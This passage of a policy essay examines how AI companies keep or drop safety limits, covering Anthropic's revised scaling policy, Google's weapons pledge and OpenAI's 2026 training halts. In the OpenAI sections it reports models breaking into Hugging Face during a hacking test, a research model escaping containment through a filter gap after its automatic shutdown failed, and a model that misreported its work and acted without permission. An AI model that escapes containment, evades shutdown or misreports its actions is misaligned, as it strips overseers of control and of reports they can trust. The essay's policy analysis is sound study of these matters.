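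Version 3.0 didn't mention pausing in any other situation. Anthropic added a note about this in version 3.1, on 2 April. In the current wording, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the promises in Appendix A "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action", such as not training or deploying a model. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification, and that seems right, since a company can always choose to pause. The note makes clear that Anthropic hasn't ruled out a pause, but it adds no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

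| Version | Promise to hold back | How a careless rival affects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind abilities | No effect except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Keep risks below acceptable levels; pause training if the required security isn't ready | Anthropic might lower the required safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all rivals with such models are safe and it doesn't yet match them | No duty to delay if the rival is close behind |
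| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a note that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | The same |

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this effect. Anthropic also found that it could afford the ASL-3 protections.

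Anthropic doubted that it could manage the next safeguards. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, a security level meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also use SL4.

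Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became this dangerous. It wrote that US policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that its own tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone that the danger was real. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of its own policy.

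Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and wasn't yet at Anthropic when it made the original promises, defended the change in a long post. Williams and Freund report an argument that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Fixed limits can have this effect in any industry. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in AI progress at just under 2, when its threshold was 2, which shows that the temptation can remain after a rewrite as long as anything important depends on crossing a threshold.

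Karnofsky also argues that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that anyone who doesn't want to be bound could say the same. A promise about unfamiliar technology will sometimes require the wrong thing, but a company isn't restrained by a promise it keeps only while it still agrees with it. Karnofsky does think a company could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, which he has written down but not published.

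In the policy itself, Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a "collective action problem". The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards and the others continue without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

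### When a pause makes the world less safe

This argument can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe that Anthropic's own models would add. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of catastrophe from its rivals' models if Anthropic pauses, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the chance from those models if it proceeds. The total risk is about *r*<sub>1</sub> if Anthropic pauses and *r*<sub>2</sub> + *a* if it doesn't. So:

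**Proceeding lowers the total risk only if *a* < *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>.**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals pose a 5% risk if Anthropic pauses and a 4.5% risk if it proceeds, perhaps because they adopt some of its safety methods. Anthropic's presence then removes half a percentage point of risk. If its own models add 1%, the total rises from 5% to 5.5%, and pausing is safer. If they add 0.3%, the total falls to 4.8%, and proceeding is safer. (Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because two catastrophes could both happen. If the risks are independent, the break-even value of *a* is 0.52% instead of 0.5%.)

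The answer also depends on how governments and rivals react. In the third row below, a pause alarms governments enough to lower the risk from rivals. In the last row, rivals speed up to keep pace with Anthropic, so its presence makes their models more dangerous.

| Risk from Anthropic (*a*) | Risk from rivals if it pauses (*r*<sub>1</sub>) | Risk from rivals if it proceeds (*r*<sub>2</sub>) | Total if it pauses | Total if it proceeds | Safer choice |
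|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 5.5% | Pause |
| 0.3% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 4.8% | Proceed |
| 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% | Pause |
| 0.3% | 5% | 5.2% | 5% | 5.5% | Pause |

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic makes its rivals safer. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later added similar filters for biological requests. But the policy that other companies were copying included a promise to pause. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will now follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without adding the new reports. If so, some of Anthropic's influence came from the pause commitment, which it dropped in order to preserve that influence.

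People also disagree about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. The researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks voluntary slowdowns could plausibly have led to an international agreement in 2024 but no longer can. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed, adding that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

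A commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that Anthropic was treating political will as something outside its control. McInnis argued that developers can help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Seven months after the rewrite, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, although he did not call for a complete stop. *r*<sub>1</sub> therefore depends partly on what Anthropic's leaders say in public, so they can't treat it as fixed when they decide whether to pause.

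Anthropic hasn't published estimates of *r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>2</sub>. In the policy, it wrote only that a pause by one developer "could result in a world that is less safe". That possibility is a good reason not to promise to pause in every case, but to justify proceeding in any particular case, the company would have to show that its own risk was smaller than the reduction in risk it brought about elsewhere.

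The company could also choose an option between pausing and proceeding, such as continuing to train models for safety research but releasing them only to trusted users. Suppose this lowered *a* from 0.3% to 0.1% and raised *r*<sub>2</sub> from 4.5% to 4.6% because Anthropic had less influence. The total would be 4.7%, lower than with a full release or a complete pause. A developer that wants to minimise total risk has to consider such options, but the collective action argument, as Anthropic states it, compares only the two extremes.

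### Who can accept the argument

The inequality compares one risk of catastrophe with another and leaves out ordinary benefits of AI, such as medicine and growth. Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe could therefore accept it. That person would want Anthropic to proceed in the second row of the table and pause in the others. A supporter of balancing might let it proceed in every row if the models did enough good.

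A limit on a developer's own acts leads to a different conclusion. If Anthropic's models are allowed to pose a risk of at most 0.01%, then a 0.3% risk is thirty times the limit, and it doesn't matter that the world would be safer overall. Anthropic took roughly this position in 2023, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

The policy now mixes the two kinds of reason. In the same sentence, Anthropic warns that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to "do safety research and advance the public benefit". Losing safety research could increase the risk of catastrophe, so it belongs in the inequality, but losing the chance to benefit the public counts only for someone who is willing to balance benefits against that risk. A reader can therefore accept the argument about total risk without accepting the policy's aim that the benefits of Anthropic's models should exceed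 their costs.

The obvious objection to a limit on a company's own acts is that it makes no difference to victims whose model killed them. If proceeding really lowers the total risk from 5% to 4.8%, a company that pauses avoids contributing to the risk itself but leaves everyone in more danger. Mowshowitz reports that Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, still thinks there is a reasonably strong case, based on what a decent person would do, against imposing a material existential risk on the planet.

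Such a limit is also more practical, because *a* is hard to estimate but at least concerns models that the company can test. The difference between *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> depends on what rivals and governments would do in two possible futures, only one of which will happen. If the estimates of 5% and 4.5% could each be wrong by half a percentage point, the difference could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5 points, so Anthropic couldn't be sure that it made its rivals safer at all. A company that profits from proceeding will find it easy to believe a favourable figure, and nobody will be able to disprove it.

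Suppose, in the two-company case, that the total risk is 1% if both companies pause, 5% if only one does, and 4.8% if neither does. A company that cared only about total risk would pause if it expected the other to pause, and proceed if it expected the other to proceed. Economists call this an assurance problem. Each company needs good evidence that the other will pause, but neither needs to make an unconditional promise.

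Anthropic's promise to match rivals that have contained the risk is of this sort, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. The problem is also harder if companies care about money, because a company that kept going while its rival paused could take the rival's customers. It might therefore proceed even if it trusted the rival to stop.

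A regulator could solve both versions of the problem by stopping all developers at once. Anthropic agrees that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to apply its industry recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation than it had by early 2026, though they acknowledge that the political climate made this difficult.

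### Small additions to a growing risk

A company can cite its competitors to argue that its presence lowers the total risk, as the inequality requires, or to make the similar-sounding argument that it adds little to that risk. Footnote 17 used the second argument, which sets a much easier standard to meet and is much more dangerous when many companies use it.

Suppose rivals' models already pose a 5% risk, and each developer allows itself to release a model that increases the total by up to a tenth. The first release takes the risk to 5.5%. The next developer compares its model with this new total, so it may add slightly more. After ten such releases, the risk is about 13% (5% × 1.1<sup>10</sup>), although no single release raised it by more than a tenth. This couldn't happen if each release had to lower the total risk and the estimates were right.

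Kaplan's defence of the rewrite falls between the two arguments. He described a scenario in which others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". If that were true, Anthropic's going ahead wouldn't raise the total risk. But a company could believe this about every release and be slightly wrong each time, and the small added risks would accumulate.

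In an interview about the rewrite, Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but saw a related danger in losing fixed thresholds. Painter worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could at least have halted development and drawn attention.

Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks is a partial answer. If Anthropic is candid, the total risk shouldn't rise unnoticed, but it could still rise, because the policy doesn't set a level at which the company must stop. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk, while still defending the release, would provoke as strong a reaction as a pause. A fixed baseline would be a better protection. Anthropic used one in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' language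 models as part of the background risk.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Much of the criticism concerned the company's honesty more than the new rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus's crew bound him to stop him steering towards the Sirens. He said some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

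Mowshowitz reproduces a public example from 2023, when a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the promise in bold type. Hubinger now says he was claiming that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. That is a fair reading of the text, but it would have done little to reassure the critic, who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop.

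The company's statements support both sides. When it announced its first policy, Anthropic (2023) called its commitments "our current best guess" and said that it would almost certainly need to correct course. It also required its board to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But it described the rules as commitments throughout. Few readers would have expected a correction to remove the central one, the commitment to pause, and Anthropic let people believe that it wouldn't.

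Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that people had relied on that belief. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Thomas acknowledged having presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they were, as many other employees had, and said this showed "pretty poor judgement". Thomas disputed the charge about voluntary promises, saying they had been meant to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

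Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable" given the company's aims, but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, and credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model.

This position is more coherent than it may sound, because no court or regulator could enforce the promise and only public anger did. If people forgive every company that has a good reason for breaking its word, the next promise will be worth less. Karnofsky, by contrast, wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that weakening a commitment is bad in itself. That would let a company correct its mistakes more easily, but it would also let the company escape any commitment by persuading people that circumstances had changed.

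Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, went further and said that AI companies that promise to do something expensive later always "renege as soon as the bill comes due", with one partial exception. The ASL-3 protections are a partial counterexample, since Anthropic promised them in 2023, before it knew how to build them, and put them into use in 2025. Anthropic kept that promise when doing so was moderately burdensome, but it abandoned its pause commitment when it expected that keeping it would also mean falling behind its rivals.

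### Better an honest retreat than an empty promise?

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They compare three things that Anthropic could have done:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind;
- keep the promise and use the exception in footnote 17 when the time came, which would have given the company a reason to call its marginal risk small even if it wasn't;
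- drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the last. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so in their view the world lost little and gained regular reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They also stress that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use.

Williams and Freund's comparison leaves out a narrower promise: Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause unless it showed someone independent that proceeding would lower the total risk. That would have addressed the collective action problem without leaving the decision to the company. They do suggest some smaller promises, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability, and neither of these would have required Anthropic to fall behind a rival.

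Anthropic also still has an incentive to play down marginal risk, because it can use low marginal risk to justify a release. But that argument needs approval from the board and the Trust, and an argument from benefits doesn't, so an executive who wants to proceed may find it easiest to call the benefits large. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

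In a second post with the same title, Mowshowitz focuses on the policy's lack of a rule for the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He expects Anthropic to proceed in that situation as long as it believes it is sufficiently safer than the competitor. This standard would drop if the competitor became less safe. Mowshowitz also fears that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He points out that the policy requires a "strong argument" for safety but doesn't specify who decides whether an argument is strong.

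Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to behave better than its policy requires. But he doubts that it will ever accept a long and costly pause, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it does. Anthropic's pauses in November 2026 are an early test of that prediction.

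## What companies did when other limits came under pressure

Anthropic's pause commitment is a single case and can't show whether absolute limits usually fail under pressure, and the record of other limits is mixed. Google gave up a ban on weapons work and several companies missed the Seoul deadline, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted on limits when doing so had drawbacks for them. Psychologists studying a similar question in individuals have found that many people who call a value absolute will trade it away under some conditions.

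### How firmly people hold absolute values

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "taboo trade-off" to mean weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked some participants to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Others read about an administrator who could save only one of two sick children. The researchers also varied how long the administrator took to decide.

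Taking a long time to decide raised participants' opinion of the administrator choosing between two children but lowered their opinion of the one weighing a child against money, even when he saved the boy.

The public may judge an AI company in the same way. If a company announced that it had spent weeks weighing its revenue against a small chance of mass death, it would look bad even if it then withheld the model. So the company has a reason to announce an absolute limit, whether or not it expects to keep it.

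Tetlock's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003) adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as a choice between two sacred things. The hospital's $1 million, for example, could pay to treat other children. Such a description may be accurate, so people aren't necessarily wrong to be persuaded by it, but a company could also use one to justify dropping a limit. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it compared the danger from its own models with the danger from less careful developers, not with its profits. Tetlock's research shows that people would find this argument easier to accept than one about money, but it can't show whether the argument was right.

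In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how serious people are about "protected values", which they say they would never trade for any benefit. Many participants gave up this position when the harm was small enough or unlikely enough. Some also changed their minds after trying to think of exceptions. Baron and Leshner concluded that people often state such values without having thought through the cases they would cover.

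A catastrophe caused by AI would do great harm, but any one model may be very unlikely to cause it. An executive could sincerely believe that no benefit justifies killing 10 million people and still feel comfortable with a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. A red line set at a low probability is therefore the kind of limit that Baron and Leshner's participants found easiest to give up.

Other people become more stubborn when someone offers them money to compromise. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked 601 Israeli settlers about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up land. Settlers who considered the land sacred were angrier about a deal when it included money.

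All these participants answered questions about hypothetical choices. Companies' behaviour could differ in either direction, because their choices are real, they have investors to satisfy, and their executives change.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI principles. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. They also contained the balancing clause discussed earlier.

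Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said in explanation that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had already deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024.

Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years. When Google made it, the pledge meant losing one contract, and it helped calm angry staff. By 2025 military AI was a much larger market, and Google's competitors were selling to it. The pledge was absolute in form, though it didn't concern catastrophic accidents, and Google abandoned it for much the same reason that Anthropic later gave for dropping its pause commitment.

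Google's new principles keep a version of the balancing clause. Outsiders could tell that Google had dropped its ban on weapons, but they have no figures to check whether the benefits of its products substantially outweigh the risks, so the clause's survival doesn't show that Google has followed it more faithfully.

### The companies that missed the Seoul deadline

A large company needs few resources to write a safety framework, but many of the Seoul signatories missed the deadline to publish one, the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, METR counted published frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories. Its list did not include six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) or two later ones (MiniMax and 01.ai).

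xAI met the deadline only in part. On 10 February 2025, it published a draft that applied to future models it hadn't yet begun to develop, and it promised a final version within three months. It took six.

Some of these companies may have decided that they weren't building frontier models. Inflection AI, for example, signed two months after Microsoft had hired most of its staff. But the commitments made no exception for companies that changed their plans, and nobody penalised the companies that failed to publish.

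Signatories with frameworks could still argue about what they had promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published a detailed account of the safety tests only at the end of April. It had called the March version experimental, and said it was honouring its commitments.

These cases show that companies can break a promise even when it is easy to keep. Companies seem to need some other reason to keep it, such as staff who care about it or outsiders who will notice if they don't. The cases don't show red lines giving way, because the companies that published nothing never drew one.

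### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first serious test came on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections it had promised twenty months earlier. The company hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out.

The protections had real drawbacks. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described a prototype of the filters for dangerous requests. The prototype increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, to make theft harder.

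But the safeguards were ready on the day of the release, so the rule didn't make Anthropic give up a model. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before the release. The case is good evidence that a fixed rule can make a company build safeguards in time, but we can learn little from it about what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

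OpenAI stopped work several times in the late summer of 2026, for different reasons and under different rules.

In July, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI later found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

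On 18 August, OpenAI cited both events as signs that the risks were growing and announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

The next halt followed an escape on 20 September. An internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline, and through it contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

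OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. It also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with better alignment.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company would work on the safety of later models instead. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, like Zeff's article, describes a decision not to release the model.

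| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (September) | A research model reached an outside chatbot | Training resumed on 1 October |
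| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | More deception and more unauthorised actions than its predecessor | OpenAI moved on to later models |

The August halt was the closest to a red line. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt at Critical, and OpenAI acted on only preliminary evidence. But the Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the decision, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. It released Astra 27 days after deciding the model might be Critical. The rule seems to have affected what OpenAI did, although OpenAI also decided what the rule required.

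No published threshold explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the framework's three tracked areas covers lying to users or exceeding their instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders couldn't have known from the framework where that bar was.

OpenAI also set its own conditions for resuming training in September. Beaumont quotes its promise to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted eleven days at most, counting from the escape, and the public learned on 23 October that it had ended. In a separate review, METR and Redwood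 Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### What the halts cost OpenAI

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Its operating loss had grown faster, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. The new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

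The August pause may still have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later ones. Some sceptics quoted by 刘 suspected that the pause was marketing. Others wondered whether companies would start blaming safety concerns whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was the real reason.

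Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, but a model that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is also a bad product. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car with unreliable brakes and found it "peculiar that we even debate this". OpenAI could also keep selling the previous version. Its decision therefore doesn't show whether it would withhold a popular model that had a small chance of helping a terrorist.

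In the same collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because he thought such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

### Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits

Anthropic kept two of its limits in February 2026 under much more direct pressure. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to agree.

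Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage. Other defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude under that label, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract. The company told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

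Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

Two days before its refusal, Anthropic had replaced the policy that contained its pause commitment. The argument that competitors would go ahead anyway applied to both promises. If Anthropic wouldn't supply the Pentagon, another company would, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline (with similar restrictions, by its account). Anthropic accepted the argument when it would have had to stop building frontier models, but rejected it when it stood to lose the Pentagon and some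 of the Pentagon's suppliers as customers.

The military limits were also more specific than the pause commitment. They prohibited particular uses, so Anthropic's staff and the public would have known at once if the company had given them up. The pause commitment depended on uncertain tests and on safeguards that Anthropic hadn't finished defining. This fits the argument that bright lines work better for specific acts than for estimated risk.

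Neither comparison shows that Anthropic's position on weapons is absolute. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them, so the limit could change if the technology improves. The refusal also won the company admirers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on that when it refused, and the threatened losses were large. Of the limits that companies kept, these two are the strongest evidence that a company will sometimes accept serious losses.

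### Anthropic's slowdown in November 2026

By November, Anthropic no longer had a general duty to pause, but it slowed down anyway. Amodei announced the slowdown on 30 November in the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause has no fixed end date. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), it will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

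Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay. He may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

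Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

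Suppose a company needs 90 days (an invented figure) to build each model and can't start the next until it is allowed to use the last one. With no waiting period, it builds about four models a year.

| Waiting period | Time between models | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2.0 |

The 14-day wait would have a smaller effect in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models. The wait would give Anthropic two weeks to notice a problem before a new model helped design its successor.

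According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### Did a rule or the company's judgement produce the slowdown?

Anthropic's policy allowed the delay but didn't require it. The policy requires a delay in two situations, and Amodei didn't claim that Anthropic was in either. He argued that six weeks was a long time because American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart", which makes a clear lead unlikely.

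*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the pause. Anthropic had "recently decided" that training the next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it waited. The pause worked like a red line, except that Anthropic drew the line shortly before applying it. The quoted passage doesn't define the standard, so outsiders won't be able to check in January whether Anthropic has met it.

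The old policy could have led to much the same delay, but that pause would have lasted until Anthropic met a written security standard. This one lasts until the company's leaders are satisfied. Supporters of the rewritten policy can reasonably say that Anthropic didn't need a rule to make it pause, while critics can reply that nothing would have prevented it from deciding not to.

Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time, so a rule may follow. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Amodei also wants legislation to stop any developer from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a law would hold Anthropic and its American competitors to a limit similar to the one Anthropic gave up. Amodei also makes a broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever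 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him of this.

It is harder to judge how much the slowdown hurt Anthropic. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up half that lead. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when trading opened, so investors didn't seem worried. They may have been relieved, or expected the delay to be short.

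The company was also under pressure from critics. On the day it went public, eleven days before the announcement, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice for reasons that outsiders can't see. The November measures could be either a sacrifice of this kind or a forced choice. They don't yet amount to the long pause, with heavy sacrifices, that Mowshowitz expects the company never to accept.

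### Cheap promises and promises that nobody can check

Keeping an easy promise, one that requires little sacrifice, is weak evidence that a company will keep a hard one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. A principled company always keeps an easy promise and keeps a hard one 80% of the time, while an opportunistic company keeps an easy promise 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time.

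If we start with even odds that the company is principled, keeping five easy promises raises them to about 1.7 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.9<sup>5</sup>), a probability of 63%. Keeping one hard promise raises them to 8 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.1), or 89%. Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is therefore stronger evidence than a long list of reports published on time or the withholding of a model that customers would have disliked.

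The public also sees an unrepresentative sample of limits. A newspaper will report that Google has dropped its ban on weapons, but nobody will report that a company decided at an early meeting not to build something its rules prohibited. This makes absolute limits look weaker than they are. But most limits have never been hard to keep, and counting those as successes has the opposite effect.

Counting broken promises is an especially misleading way to compare red lines with balancing. If Anthropic had released its next model in December instead of pausing, it could have said that the benefits exceeded the costs, and since it paused, it can say that the costs were too high. Either decision would be consistent with the policy's aim, so a balancing rule can go for years without a visible violation even if the company never weighs costs and benefits honestly.

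It would be fairer to compare what companies did with dangerous models under each kind of rule. In August, OpenAI had a fixed threshold and paused some of its training for two weeks. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least six weeks, though it had no rule that required it to stop.

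## Rules that combine an upper limit with balancing below it

A developer can combine a fixed limit with a calculation of costs and benefits, as many older industries do. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two thresholds. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable. When risk is below that threshold, operators must still keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP comes from British safety law, and British regulators have built a detailed system on it.

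### How Britain decides which risks are tolerable

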